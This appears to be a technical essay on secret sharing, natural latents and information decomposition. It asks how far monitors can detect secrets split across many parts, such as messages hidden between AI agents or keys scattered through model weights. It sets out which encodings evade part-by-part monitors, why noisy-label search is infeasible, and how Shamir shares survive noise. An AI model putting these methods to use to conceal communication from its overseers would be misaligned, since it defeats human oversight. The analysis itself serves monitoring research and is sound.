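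*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* gives a general method for finding such limits. It redraws every part at once, each from its distribution given the original values of the others, and treats the redrawn set as a latent. If that latent has large errors, the post's theorem rules out any latent with much smaller ones. In the 2-of-4 scheme, any three shares determine the fourth, so the redrawn set is the same as the original. A single share leaves 3.46 bits of uncertainty about the full set. The theorem therefore rules out any latent for which nine times the mediation error plus seven times the redundancy error is below 3.46 bits. If the two errors are equal, this excludes errors below about 0.22 bits, which is a weaker limit than the direct calculation gives.

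A monitor that searches only for redunds finds none in either Shamir's scheme or the XOR scheme. A monitor that also tests mediation could find the 6.92 bits of unexplained dependence, but it would have to compare at least three shares at a time.

### Grouping shares into blocks

If we divide the shares into disjoint blocks of at least k shares, each block determines the dealer's polynomial, so the polynomial is a redund over the blocks. The polynomial also fixes every share, so the blocks are independent given the polynomial, which makes it a mediator. The whole polynomial is therefore an exact natural latent.

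In the 2-of-4 example, shares 1 and 2 form one block, with values 0 and 4, and shares 3 and 4 form the other, with values 8 and 1. Either block determines the line 7 + 4x. The natural latent is this whole line, not just the secret 7. The secret is a redund over the two blocks, but it isn't a mediator because the blocks also share the slope.

A monitor that found this latent would still have to determine which feature of the line was the message. Natural latents are unique only up to relabelling, so the latent could equally record the line as its values at x = 5 and x = 6, and the definition does not identify the value at x = 0 as the secret.

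Two disjoint blocks of k shares require n to be at least 2k. Shamir suggested using 2k − 1 shares to protect a key, which is one too few. If the five shares of a 3-of-5 scheme are divided into two blocks, one block has at most two shares and therefore contains no information about the secret.

Smaller blocks can still have a natural latent, but it won't contain the secret. In the 3-of-4 scheme with f(x) = 7 + 4x + x² modulo 11, the shares are 1, 8, 6 and 6. For any polynomial of this degree, 3f(2) − f(1) equals 3f(3) − f(4), and here both equal 1. The holders of shares 1 and 2 can compute this number, and so can the holders of shares 3 and 4. Given its value, the two pairs are independent, so it is an exact natural latent over the pairs. A monitor that found it could detect that the pairs are related but would get no information about the secret, because any two shares in a 3-of-4 scheme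 are independent of the secret.

### Leaving out one part at a time

Wentworth and Lorell originally used the weak form of redundancy, in which all the parts but one are enough to determine the latent. In *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, they explain that the weak form is more general than the strong form but gives looser error bounds. Those bounds get looser as the number of parts grows.

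Under the weak condition, Shamir's polynomial is a natural latent over single shares whenever k is less than n, because any n − 1 shares determine it. Every exact mediator must then determine the polynomial too, so a model that fully explains the dependence among the shares has to contain the secret. This is because the shares vary independently once a mediator's value is known, so any one of them can change while the other n − 1 stay the same and still give the same polynomial. Changing the shares one at a time can produce any combination the mediator allows, so all of those combinations must give the same polynomial.

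If k equals n and all secrets are equally likely, only a constant latent satisfies the weak condition. The shares are independent, so every combination of values is possible. A latent that any n − 1 shares determine can't change when one share changes. Since changing one share at a time can turn any combination into any other, the latent has the same value for all of them.

The older test in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, whether information survives repeated resampling, divides the constructions the same way. In the 2-of-4 example, if the procedure discards share 3, the remaining values 0, 4 and 1 give the line 7 + 4x, so the redrawn share is 8 again. Resampling never changes any of the shares, so the secret survives indefinitely. In an n-of-n scheme, the remaining n − 1 shares give no information about the secret, so redrawing the missing share amounts to drawing a new secret,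 and the original is lost after one step.

*Abstractions as Redundant Information* notes that in a finite system where every combination of values is possible, the procedure eventually erases everything. Shamir's shares are an exception because few combinations are possible. In the 2-of-4 example, the four numbers must lie on a line, and only 121 of the 14,641 conceivable lists do.

| Condition | All n shares needed | Shamir's scheme, 2 ≤ k < n |
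|---|---|---|
| Each single share determines the latent | Only a constant | No natural latent |
| Each of two disjoint blocks determines it | Only a constant | Contains the secret if both blocks have at least k shares |
| Any n − 1 shares determine it | Only a constant | Whole polynomial |
| It survives repeated resampling | Secret lost at the first step | Everything survives |

*Results for single-valued parts and equally likely secrets.*

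Both of the last two conditions miss the secret in any perfect scheme with one indispensable share. If opening a vault requires the president's share and those of any two of ten clerks, leaving out the president's share removes all information about the secret, even though there are more clerks than needed. The same is true of an encrypted file copied to a thousand computers if its one-time pad key is stored in only one place. Testing either condition also requires reading n − 1 parts together, so a monitor that uses either one is a joint monitor.

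### Dogs and nanomachines

Ordinary objects raise a similar problem. Thane Ruthenis, another researcher working on natural abstractions, pointed out that the state of a single atom fits a dog, a cat or an elephant about equally well. "This is a dog" is therefore not redundant over atoms, although a large piece of the animal or a strand of its DNA would be enough to identify it.

Ruthenis's second example was a precisely engineered nanomachine, where even large pieces may not be enough to identify the machine's state. The position of one appendage might be consistent with gathering resources or with travelling quickly, and the state could depend on how several distant pieces are arranged. He considered treating successive moments as the parts, since every frame of a video of a dog shows a dog, but found this unambitious. Many useful concepts seem to be synergistic information that is also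 robust, and he asked how a theory built on redundancy could handle them.

Wentworth agreed that the strong condition is wrong for most everyday concepts, but he thought the weak condition was too weak, because a dog is still recognisable with far more than one atom missing. He wanted something in between, and suggested that if most random subsets containing 2% of the atoms are enough to recognise the dog, then perhaps the atoms have some simple statistical structure given that it is a dog, with an error that shrinks as the required percentage falls.

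He saw that XOR tricks defeat this proposal, because they can encode information so that any 2% of the parts are enough to recover it while any smaller group reveals nothing about it. But he believed that such codes need parts whose entropy grows exponentially, and he hoped that a reasonable limit on the size of each part would make the claim true.

Ruthenis also had doubts about random subsets. A short continuous passage usually reveals a book's topic better than the same number of letters picked at random, but atoms scattered across a nanomachine may reveal more about it than a single solid piece would. He suggested a hierarchy in which molecules are synergistic over atoms, tissues over molecules, and animals over tissues, but said this didn't quite work either.

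### How large the parts must be

Wentworth's belief about size is correct for one natural way of using XOR, called replicated secret sharing. In the earlier example, a cabinet opens only when at least six of eleven scientists are present. Replicated secret sharing replaces each of the cabinet's 462 locks with a random bit, chosen so that all the bits XOR to a one-bit secret, and gives each scientist the bits for the locks they could open. Any six scientists have every bit between them, while any five lack the bit for one lock and learn nothing about the secret. Each scientist has to store 252 bits.

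For a million parts and a threshold of 2%, each part would contain more bits than any physical object could store, since the number of bits would be more than 42,000 digits long.

Shamir's scheme does the same job with far smaller shares. It needs a prime larger than the number of holders, so the eleven scientists can work modulo 13 and store 4 bits each. A million parts can use the prime 1,000,003. Each share then fits in 20 bits, so a part recorded as an ordinary 32-bit number has room for one. Any 20,000 parts are then enough to recover the secret, and any 19,999 reveal nothing about it. Share size grows with the logarithm of the number of parts and doesn't depend on the threshold.

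The secret in this example meets Wentworth's 2% condition, but the parts still have about 19.5 million bits of joint dependence given the secret. If the simple structure he hoped for is independence, the claim fails even with a limit of 20 bits per part.

A tighter limit would exclude this particular code. For 2-of-n schemes with a one-bit secret, this is because each share needs at least log₂ n bits. Suppose each share can take q values, which takes log₂ q bits, and a dealer shares the secret 0 once and, independently, the secret 1 once. The two lists of shares can agree in at most one position, because if they agreed in two, those two holders couldn't tell the secrets apart. But a single share has the same distribution for both secrets, so the lists agree at any given position with probability at least 1/q. The expected number of agreements is therefore at least n/q and at most 1, so q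 must be at least n.

Joe Kilian and Noam Nisan proved a bound of this kind around 1990. According to *A New Metric and Its Scheme Construction for Evolving 2-Threshold Secret Sharing* (2022), they set out the proof in an email and never formally published it, though many later papers cite it. For k-of-n schemes, their bound is log₂(n − k + 2) bits per share. With a million parts and a 2% threshold, the bound is 19.9 bits, almost exactly what Shamir's scheme uses.

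The Kilian–Nisan bound is weak when k is close to n. If recovery takes all but one of a million shares, the bound requires only 1.6 bits per share. Bogdanov, Guo and Komargodski (2020), in *Threshold Secret Sharing Requires a Linear-Size Alphabet*, used a game-theoretic argument to prove that every scheme with 1 < k < n needs shares of at least log₂(k + 1) bits, even for a one-bit secret. This raises the requirement in the example to 19.9 bits. For any such threshold, the larger of the two bounds is within about a bit of log₂ n, so Shamir's scheme is close to the best possible. The case k = n is an exception because the XOR scheme hides one bit in one-bit shares, however many there are.

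### Leaving a gap between secrecy and recovery

These bounds assume a sharp threshold, at which adding one share to a group that reveals nothing about the secret makes it enough to recover the whole secret. A code could defeat Wentworth's condition without so sharp a threshold. In a ramp scheme, any r shares are enough to recover the secret and any s shares reveal nothing about it, but groups of intermediate size may reveal part of it. *Discrepancy for Random Linear Codes* (2026) notes that such schemes are the best achievable when there are many more shares than values each share can take.

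Bogdanov, Guo and Komargodski showed that a ramp scheme with r below n needs at least log₂((r + 1)/(r − s)) bits per share. If any 2% of a million shares must recover the secret and any 1% must reveal nothing, this is barely more than 1 bit. *Secret Sharing with Binary Shares* (Lin, Cheraghchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a generalisation of the Kilian–Nisan bound that is stricter here. It requires each share to have at least (n − s + 1)/(r − s) possible values, which is about 99 in this case, so each share needs 7 bits. Widening the gap between r and s has cut the minimum from 20 bits to 7.

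One-bit shares need a much wider gap if secrecy and recovery are both perfect. *Leakage-Resilient Non-Malleable Secret Sharing in Non-compartmentalized Models* (2019) states the condition that follows from the two bounds, which is that if each share has q possible values, the gap must be more than 1/(2q − 1) of all the shares. For one-bit shares, q is 2, so the gap must exceed a third. Recovery then takes more than a third of the shares, so no perfect scheme with one-bit shares can recover a secret from every 2% of them. In this setting, Wentworth was right that limiting the size of the shares excludes the troublesome codes.

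The restriction disappears if tiny errors are acceptable. Lin and colleagues proved that one-bit shares can work for any two fractions, however close together, provided there are enough shares. Groups holding less than the lower fraction learn almost nothing, and groups holding more than the upper one recover the secret with a negligible chance of failure. If the observer chooses in advance which shares to examine, the secret's length can approach the gap between the two fractions multiplied by the number of shares, which would be 1% of the number of shares in the example above.

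The construction uses a randomness extractor, a function that turns a long, partly known string into a shorter one that looks completely random. The dealer picks a random long string that the extractor would turn into the secret. Someone who learns only a limited number of the long string's bits learns almost nothing about the secret. The dealer then encodes the long string with an error-correcting code so that it can be recovered even if most shares are lost. No fixed binary code can correct every possible loss of more than half its bits, so this code also uses randomness. The theorem applies to sufficiently large numbers of shares and doesn't give the error for a million shares.

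Wentworth's own condition is easier to defeat because it concerns most random subsets, not every subset. Suppose a dealer flips 15,000 coins to hide a one-bit secret in a million one-bit parts. Each part is the XOR of a random selection of bits from the coin flips and the secret, and the selection used for each part is public.

An observer with 10,000 parts has 10,000 equations in 15,000 unknown coins, and the coins mask the secret completely unless some of the selections cancel. With 20,000 parts, the observer has more than enough equations to solve for all 15,001 unknowns, including the secret. For a random subset of either size, the chance of an exception is less than 1 in 2⁴⁹⁹⁸.

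So one-bit parts are enough. Given the secret, the parts still have about 985,000 bits of joint dependence, so being able to recognise the secret from most 2% subsets doesn't make the parts roughly independent. Requiring perfection doesn't avoid this problem, because the theory of natural latents has to tolerate small errors to apply to real data. A limit on size might still help when combined with noise, because noise makes these codes need more resources.

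Grouping the parts into blocks reveals this code. For almost any random division of a million parts into fifty blocks of 20,000, each block is enough to recover the secret. The secret is then a redund across the fifty blocks, even though no single part contains any information about it.

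## Monitors that examine combinations of parts

A monitor that examines combinations of parts needs a precise account of which combinations carry which information, and a feasible way to search them. Partial information decomposition is the best-known attempt at such an account. It describes perfect secret-sharing schemes exactly but leads to contradictions in other cases. The search can be easy, infeasible or impossible, depending on what information the monitor has about the secret and whether it has access to the key.

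### Decomposing the information in two parts

Williams and Beer introduced partial information decomposition in 2010. They divided the information that two parts, X₁ and X₂, give about a secret S into four terms. R is redundant information and Syn is synergistic information. U₁ and U₂ are unique information, which only one part gives. The terms satisfy three equations:

I(S;X₁) = R + U₁
I(S;X₂) = R + U₂
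I(S;X₁,X₂) = R + U₁ + U₂ + Syn

If X₁ and X₂ are XOR shares of a one-bit secret, the left-hand sides are 0, 0 and 1. As long as no term is negative, R, U₁ and U₂ must all be zero, so the whole bit is synergistic. If both parts are copies of the secret, all three left-hand sides are 1 and the whole bit is redundant.

Most cases are less clear, because three equations can't determine four unknowns. They fix only the difference R − Syn, called the interaction information. Suppose S is the pair of results from two independent coin flips, and each part records one flip. The left-hand sides are 1, 1 and 2, so R and Syn are equal, but they could have any value from 0 to 1. Williams and Beer's own measure of redundancy gives 1 bit, because each flip provides the same amount of information about the pair. Critics objected that the two flips provide different information. *The mathematical landscape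 of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) counted at least 19 approaches since 2010 and found no consensus on which is best.

### One term for each secret-sharing scheme

The number of terms in the decomposition grows from 18 for three parts to 166 for four and 7,579 for five. Each term's label lists the groups of parts that give its information. For example, {1}{2,3} is the information that part 1 gives alone and that parts 2 and 3 give only together. No group in a label contains another, since the larger group would add nothing.

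A list of this kind also describes a secret-sharing scheme, by naming the smallest groups that can recover the secret. Rauh showed that a perfect scheme puts all its information in the one term with the matching label:

| Scheme with three holders | Term that contains the secret |
|---|---|
| Three copies | {1}{2}{3} |
| Any two holders | {1,2}{1,3}{2,3} |
| Holder 1 and either of the others | {1,2}{1,3} |
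| All three holders | {1,2,3} |

The proof uses Williams and Beer's requirement that the information common to several groups can't exceed the information in any one of them. If one of the groups can't recover the secret, that group has no information about the secret, so the groups have none in common. If all of the groups can recover the secret, they have all the information about it in common. These totals determine the value of each term.

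Rauh suggested interpreting each term as a measure of how closely a system resembles the scheme with that label. He could combine independent schemes to build a system with any chosen non-negative value for each term. A monitor that could compute the full decomposition for a given secret could therefore identify which parts to read together.

### A term of −1 bit

Rauh next considered the case where the same people hold shares of two independent secrets. A natural rule is that the information common to several groups is the entropy of the secrets that every group can recover. He proved that this rule makes some terms negative.

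The proof uses the three bits of the XOR table, where X₁ and X₂ are independent coin flips and X₃ is their XOR. The target is all three bits together, which have 2 bits of entropy because any two determine the third.

1. Parts 1 and 2 have no information in common. Together they determine the target, so the target amounts to two independent secrets, one known to each part. By symmetry, no two single parts have anything in common.
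2. Part 1 and the group {2,3} have 1 bit in common, because X₂ and X₃ determine X₁. Since single parts have nothing in common, this bit belongs entirely to the term {1}{2,3}. By symmetry, {2}{1,3} and {3}{1,2} also contain 1 bit each.
3. Each of the groups {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} has access to all three of these terms. For example, {1,2} contains part 1, part 2 and the pair {1,2}. The terms therefore contribute 3 bits to what the three groups have in common.
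4. The three groups can't have more than 2 bits in common, because the target has only 2. The only other term that contributes to this total is {1,2}{1,3}{2,3}, so it must be 2 − 3 = −1 bit or lower.

Some researchers interpret negative terms as misleading information. Rauh was sceptical, because a correct observation can mislead someone on one occasion but not on average. He thought the decomposition might be missing a kind of term. The separate entropies of the three bits add up to 3 bits, but their joint entropy is only 2 bits, so 1 bit is redundant, even though no single part contains it. The joint dependence among Shamir's shares in the previous section is the same sort of redundancy.

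Liardi and colleagues found that most of the incompatibility theorems in this field use the same three-bit system. According to one of these theorems, no measure that meets the basic requirements can at the same time keep every term non-negative, assign zero redundancy to two independent coins, and stay the same when the outcomes are relabeled.

*Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) describes the problem as a failure of addition, since three 1-bit terms can't add up to a total of 2 bits. It proposes a different rule for adding the terms for three variables when the target is all three together. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) and *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) show that no rule works for every system, by giving two systems with identical terms but different total information. These results apply to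 decompositions that label their terms with lists of groups, and leave open whether a richer set of terms would work.

Rauh's result for a single perfect scheme still holds, because it follows from Williams and Beer's original requirements. It helps when the secret to look for is already known. Otherwise, a monitor has to analyse the parts themselves, as in the XOR proof, and there is no agreed decomposition for it to use.

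### Two averages that avoid the dispute

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon invariants*, point out that a full decomposition is infeasible for more than a handful of parts. They propose two averages that require only ordinary entropies, so their values don't depend on how anyone defines redundancy:

average redundancy = Σ I(S;Xᵢ) ÷ I(S;X₁,…,Xₙ)

average vulnerability = Σ I(S;Xᵢ | all other parts) ÷ I(S;X₁,…,Xₙ)

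Redundancy is the average number of single parts that give a piece of information, and vulnerability is the average number of parts whose loss would destroy it. For perfect schemes, both are easy to work out:

| Scheme | Redundancy | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| n copies | n | 0 |
| k-of-n, with 1 < k < n | 0 | 0 |
| n-of-n | 0 | n |
| President and any two of ten clerks | 0 | 1 |

A redundancy of zero means the monitor must combine parts to find the secret. But the monitor can't determine how many parts it needs from either measure, since a 2-of-10 scheme and a 9-of-10 scheme both score zero on each. The monitor must also know S and be able to estimate how much information all the parts together give about S.

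### Ruthenis's algorithm

Partial information decomposition yields amounts of information, whereas a monitor needs variables it can read. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (Ruthenis, 2025) sets out a way to construct them. Ruthenis wanted to learn hierarchies of concepts from raw data, and his method has four main steps:

1. For every group of parts, find a synergistic variable. This gives as much information as possible about the group as a whole, but none about any smaller group within it. For two independent bits, it is their XOR.
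2. Add these variables to the original parts, and from then on treat them all alike.
3. For every set of variables in this larger pool, extract the information that all its members repeat.
4. Remove from each result anything that a larger set also repeats, and discard the results that are left empty.

The method needs no outside target, so in principle it could find a secret that nobody had specified.

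Ruthenis used Shamir's scheme as a test case. He had argued that an abstraction should need all its components, but no particular share in a k-of-n scheme is needed if k is less than n. He answered that every group of k shares has a synergistic variable containing the same information, so step 3 gathers these variables into one.

This works only if step 1 makes consistent choices. In the 2-of-4 example modulo 11, the secret and the slope of the line are equally valid synergistic variables for shares 1 and 2, because each is independent of either share alone. Each contains 3.46 bits, the maximum for such a variable. If the algorithm chose the secret for shares 1 and 2 but the slope for shares 3 and 4, the two variables would be independent, and step 3 would find nothing in common. Ruthenis lists the exact definition of a synergistic variable as an open problem.

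He also acknowledged that the method counts some information twice. Two independent bits have 2 bits of entropy, but adding their XOR makes the description three bits long. For ten independent bits, the pool would contain 1,023 one-bit variables. He called this a major inconvenience because the aim was to find the shortest description of the data. He suggested that synergistic variables might describe what type of system the parts belong to, in which case the total should include information about the model as well as the data. He warned that this idea was recent and might be confused.

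The amount of computation grows even faster than the number of groups, because step 3 considers every set of variables in the enlarged pool. Five parts can produce 31 variables, which form about 2 billion sets. With ten parts, the number of sets has 308 digits. Ruthenis expected any practical version to use heuristics to choose which groups to try.

### Collections of groups and condensation

A commenter on Ruthenis's post suggested dropping synergistic variables and defining a redund over a collection of groups, which may overlap. Every group in the collection must determine the redund. In Shamir's scheme, the secret is a redund over the collection of all groups of k shares. The single-part, block and leave-one-out conditions in the previous section are special cases of this, and the labels in Rauh's table are collections of the same kind. Ruthenis replied that the definition felt more correct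 than his own. The definition specifies what a monitor should look for, but the monitor still has to find the right collection.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is another attempt to identify the variables that any good model of some data would contain. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains it with the example of an information desk. The clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions, a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible, so facts relevant to two questions go in a notebook tagged with both. A condensation is perfect if, for every set of questions, the notebooks fetched contain no more information than the answers.

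XOR makes this impossible. If the questions are the values of X, Y and Z in the XOR table, each answer contains 1 bit and any two contain 2 bits, so no two questions can share a notebook. A visitor who asks all three receives 3 bits, although 2 would be enough. Putting both coin flips in one notebook solves that problem, but then a visitor who asks only about X receives 2 bits instead of 1. Demski says such failures occur because interaction information can be negative. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) gives the general condition that each latent in a perfect condensation must be recoverable from any single variable it contributes to, which is the same strong redundancy that secret sharing prevents.

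Another commenter told Ruthenis that he could ignore synergy, as condensation does, and accept approximate results where it occurs. Ruthenis doubted that ignoring such a major feature of reality would be productive. A monitor that ignores synergy can miss a message even when the condensation is perfect. If the questions are just the values of two independent XOR shares, one notebook for each share is a perfect condensation, but neither notebook contains the message.

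Eisenstat has since loosened the condition in *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026), where a latent need only be recoverable from enough of the variables it contributes to. Shamir's polynomial satisfies this condition because any k shares determine it. Eisenstat's example uses dice with unknown biases. Each observation is the sum of rolls from two of the dice, so one observation reveals little about either bias, but many together reveal both. He says the theory still needs less artificial examples. It also lacks an algorithm for finding the latents, a gap that *Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) notes in the original paper.

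### How many combinations there are

The simplest joint monitor tests every group of a given size. For 1,000 parts, the number of groups rises steeply:

| Parts in each group | Number of groups | Time at a billion tests per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 0.0005 seconds |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 0.17 seconds |
| 10 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 8 million years |

Testing every group is practical when there are few parts. The transcripts of ten agents, for example, form only 1,013 groups of two or more. But a single layer of a large language model has thousands of neurons, which form far too many groups to test.

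A monitor can read all 1,000 parts together instead of testing groups one at a time, since the full set includes every smaller group. It then has to work out how the parts encode the secret. How difficult this is depends on whether it has labels, meaning the known secrets from past cases.

### Searching without labels

Suppose a system splits a secret into XOR shares, all values of the secret are equally likely, and the monitor has no labels. As the previous section showed, the shares have the same distribution as independent coin flips, so any test raises an alarm at the same rate for real shares as for noise. Reading all the shares together, collecting more data or using more computing power won't help.

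This argument compares shares with random noise, so it doesn't apply if randomness is itself suspicious. A monitor might reasonably flag a component that should hold a word count but contains perfectly random bits.

It also doesn't apply to a Shamir scheme in which the monitor can see more than k shares, because the monitor could discover the rules that connect the shares without knowing any of the secrets. The monitor would still need other evidence to tell which feature of the polynomial was the message.

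### Searching with labels

If an overseer sets up test cases and knows what the system is keeping secret in each one, the monitor can use those secrets as labels. For example, if the secret is the XOR of an unknown subset of 1,000 one-bit parts, the monitor can find the right subset among about 10³⁰¹ possibilities by solving simultaneous linear equations.

A case with three parts shows how. Let t₁ be 1 if part 1 belongs to the subset and 0 if it doesn't, and define t₂ and t₃ in the same way. Each labelled example gives an equation, with addition modulo 2 so that 1 + 1 = 0:

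| Parts | Secret | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | t₁ + t₂ = 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | t₂ + t₃ = 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | t₁ + t₂ + t₃ = 0 |

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives t₃ = −1, which is 1 modulo 2. The second equation then gives t₂ = 0, and the first gives t₁ = 1. The secret is therefore the XOR of parts 1 and 3.

For 1,000 parts, 1,010 random examples are enough to identify the subset with a probability above 99.9%. Solving the equations takes roughly a billion simple operations, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second. The size of the subset makes no difference. Unlike the linear probes in the first section, this method can handle XOR, because it adds modulo 2. But it requires knowing how the system represents bits, which may not be obvious from a layer of activations.

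Errors in the labels make the problem far harder, because solving the equations means adding them together, and the errors accumulate. If one label in ten is wrong, a sum of ten equations is correct only 55% of the time, and a sum of a hundred is correct barely more than half the time. The errors may come entirely from the monitor, for example because it guessed some of the secrets wrongly. In that case, the system can still read its own message.

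Computer scientists call this problem learning parity with noise. About 1,900 noisy examples contain enough information to identify which of 1,000 parts belong to the subset, but no one knows a fast way to extract it. The running time of the best general methods grows almost exponentially with the number of parts. Most cryptographers believe no efficient method exists, and some encryption schemes rely on this, but nobody has proved it.

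Checking all small groups is still feasible. A monitor could check all 166 million groups of three against a few hundred noisy examples in seconds or minutes. Checking every group of ten would take far too long. Faster methods exist, but the computation they need also rises steeply with the size of the group.

The same problem arises without labels if the secret is predictable. If a one-bit secret is 0 nine times in ten, each share equals the XOR of the others nine times in ten. The monitor can treat one share as a noisy label for the rest, but if the shares are scattered among 1,000 parts, it again has to learn a parity with noise. If the secret is always 0, there is no noise, and the monitor can use linear algebra to find the shares.

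### Where the key is kept

Labels don't help against a one-time pad whose key the monitor can't see. Each key is used once, so knowing an old message reveals only that message's key. If one agent writes ciphertexts and another holds the keys, a monitor needs both agents' records to read a new message.

If the key is stored in the model that the monitor is inspecting, the message is no longer secret in Shannon's sense, because the monitor can see both the ciphertext and the key. Only the difficulty of finding the key and working out how the model uses it protects the message.

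The computation needed to find a hidden key varies enormously. If a model XORs every message with the same stored string, a monitor can recover that string by XORing one known message with its ciphertext. A modern cipher with a 128-bit key resists this attack, and trying every possible key is impractical. But if the key is stored as an unbroken run of 128 bits in a model with 10 billion 16-bit weights, it could start in only about 160 billion places. A monitor that knew the cipher could test them all in under three minutes at a billion tries per second.

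If the model instead computes the key from weights scattered throughout the network, the monitor can't use this shortcut and would have to identify that computation or find another weakness.

Two copies of the same model have the same weights, so they could share a key without sending it to each other. An overseer who reads only their messages can't see the key, but it is somewhere in the data available to an overseer who can inspect the weights.

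## The cost of surviving noise and of using a hidden message

A message spread across many parts is easy to damage, because an error in any one part can spoil it. It also has no effect until a system uses it. Protecting the message from errors and using it can each leave traces for a monitor to detect.

### Errors in XOR shares

Suppose a dealer splits one bit into 100 XOR shares, and each share has a 1% chance of flipping before anyone combines them. The recovered bit is wrong whenever an odd number of shares flip, so it is right only about 57% of the time, little better than guessing.

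To see why, write 0 as +1 and 1 as −1, so that XOR becomes multiplication. Noise multiplies each share by −1 with probability p and by +1 otherwise, which averages 1 − 2p. If the errors are independent, these averages multiply, so the recovered bit has a correlation of (1 − 2p)ⁿ with the secret. The chance that it is right is half of 1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01:

| Shares | Correlation with the secret | Chance of recovering the right bit |
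|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 98% |
| 10 | 0.82 | 91% |
| 100 | 0.13 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 0.000000002 | 50% |

Copies behave in the opposite way. At the same error rate, a majority vote among three copies is wrong only 0.03% of the time.

*Boolean functions* (2018) gives the equivalent formula for arithmetic modulo a prime q. If each share changes to a random other value with probability ε, each share multiplies the correlation by 1 − qε/(q − 1). For example, if 100 shares modulo 11 add up to the secret and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, their sum is right 39% of the time, compared with 9% for a random guess.

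Noise damages XOR more than any other yes-or-no function of the same independent fair bits. Makkeh, Theis and Vicente (2020), in *Partial Information Decomposition of Boolean Functions*, use the fact that any such function of n bits is a weighted sum of XORs of different groups of those bits. The squares of the weights add up to 1, and noise multiplies the contribution from a group of size s by (1 − 2p)ˢ. XOR of all n bits has its whole weight on the largest group, which noise shrinks the most. According to *Interactions of Computational Complexity Theory and Mathematics* (2017), the most stable function among those that give both answers equally often is a "dictatorship", which depends on a single bit, so a part-by-part monitor would find it immediately.

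The rule also limits encodings between these extremes. Suppose a secret bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and no group of fewer than k parts gives any information about it. Then every group smaller than k has zero weight, and the correlation after noise is at most (1 − 2p)ᵏ, however the recipient decodes the parts. This limit applies only if the parts are otherwise independent coin flips, so a dealer can exceed it by making them depend on one another.

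Makkeh and colleagues also connect noise to partial information decomposition. For a function of two independent fair bits, they add up the probabilities that flipping each input changes the output, and show that

total sensitivity = 2 × Syn + U₁ + U₂.

For XOR, Syn is 1 bit and the unique terms are zero, so the sensitivity is 2. Flipping either input always changes the output. For AND, the sensitivity is 1 because flipping either input changes the output half the time. Redundant information doesn't appear in the sum. The same quantity, with any number of inputs, is the numerator of the average vulnerability that Gutknecht and colleagues proposed.

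The simplest way to protect XOR shares is to copy them. If the dealer stores each of the 100 shares in three places and the recipient takes a majority vote on each, the recovered bit is right 97% of the time instead of 57%. But a monitor that looks for repeated information would now find 100 bits, each in three places. No single bit gives information about the secret, but together they reveal which parts to combine.

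### Correcting wrong shares

Shamir's scheme handles errors better. McEliece and Sarwate (1981) pointed out in *On sharing secrets and Reed-Solomon codes* that the scheme is closely related to Reed–Solomon codes, which protect data by storing more points on a polynomial than are needed to determine it. The error-correction methods for those codes also work on Shamir's shares.

In the 2-of-4 example modulo 11, the secret is 7, the line is 7 + 4x and the shares are 0, 4, 8 and 1. If an error changes the third share from 8 to 5, the line still passes through three of the four points, and no other line passes through more than two. Someone who knows that at most one share is wrong can therefore find the line, the secret and the error.

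A recipient with n shares can correct any e errors if and only if n ≥ k + 2e. If two polynomials each disagreed with the list in at most e places, they would agree with each other in at least n − 2e places. When n ≥ k + 2e, that is at least k places, which is enough to make them the same polynomial. Each wrong share therefore requires two extra shares, while a missing share requires one, because the recipient also has to work out which share is wrong.

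A large scheme can combine this protection with a high threshold. A 90-of-100 scheme reveals nothing to anyone with 89 shares, yet it can correct five wrong shares. If each share has a 1% chance of being wrong, five or fewer will be wrong 99.95% of the time. A threshold scheme can therefore tolerate noise that would nearly destroy a secret split by XOR.

The shares have to be larger because a scheme with 100 holders needs a prime above 100, which takes about seven bits per share. If each bit flips 1% of the time, about seven shares in 100 will be wrong. A scheme with a threshold of 70 would still recover the right secret more than 99.8% of the time.

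Deliberate tampering is harder to survive. Suppose an adversary can read and change any t of the shares. The threshold must be at least t + 1 to keep the secret from the adversary, and correcting t errors then takes at least 3t + 1 shares, so t must be less than a third of the total. Cevallos, Fehr and colleagues explain in *Unconditionally-Secure Robust Secret Sharing with Compact Shares* that recovery above this limit is possible only if fewer than half the shares may be wrong. Even then, it has a small chance of failure and requires the dealer to add further information, such as tags that let holders check one another's shares.

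### Surviving the loss of half the parts

All this protection relies on dependence among the parts. In Shamir's scheme, the dependence amounts to n − k shares' worth of information, and n − k is also the maximum number of shares that can be lost while the secret remains recoverable.

When a secret can survive large losses, a monitor can find more than dependence. Suppose the parts of a secret S are divided into two halves, A and B, and S survives the loss of any half of its parts. A must still determine S if B is lost, so H(S|A) = 0. Likewise, H(S|B) = 0. S is therefore a redund over the two halves.

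The halves must also have at least as much information in common as the secret contains. Because A determines S, A gives at least as much information about B as S does:

I(A;B) ≥ I(S;B) = H(S).

If the secret S is a 128-bit key, the halves share at least 128 bits of information. If each half leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about S, they share at least H(S) − 2ε bits.

Any division into halves works, so a monitor doesn't need to know how the system encoded the secret or which parts matter most. Every variable that makes the halves independent also determines the secret, by the theorem on mediators and redunds. For Shamir's scheme, that variable is the whole polynomial, which is the natural latent over blocks.

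The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wants researchers to prove more results about the limits of concealment. Its research agenda, *Information Theory and Cryptography*, covers both protocols that work and barriers that no monitor could overcome. The trade-off between robustness and concealment is a modest result of this kind. It shows that both halves contain information about the secret, but extracting that information could still be computationally infeasible, for example if each half stores the secret in a differently scrambled form.

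### Exact copies, small losses and the wrong blocks

The trade-off does not apply when there is no noise. Computers normally copy files and messages exactly, so a system can store XOR shares in them without protection against noise. But an overseer can add noise, for instance by paraphrasing messages between AI agents, and researchers have measured how much hidden text survives this.

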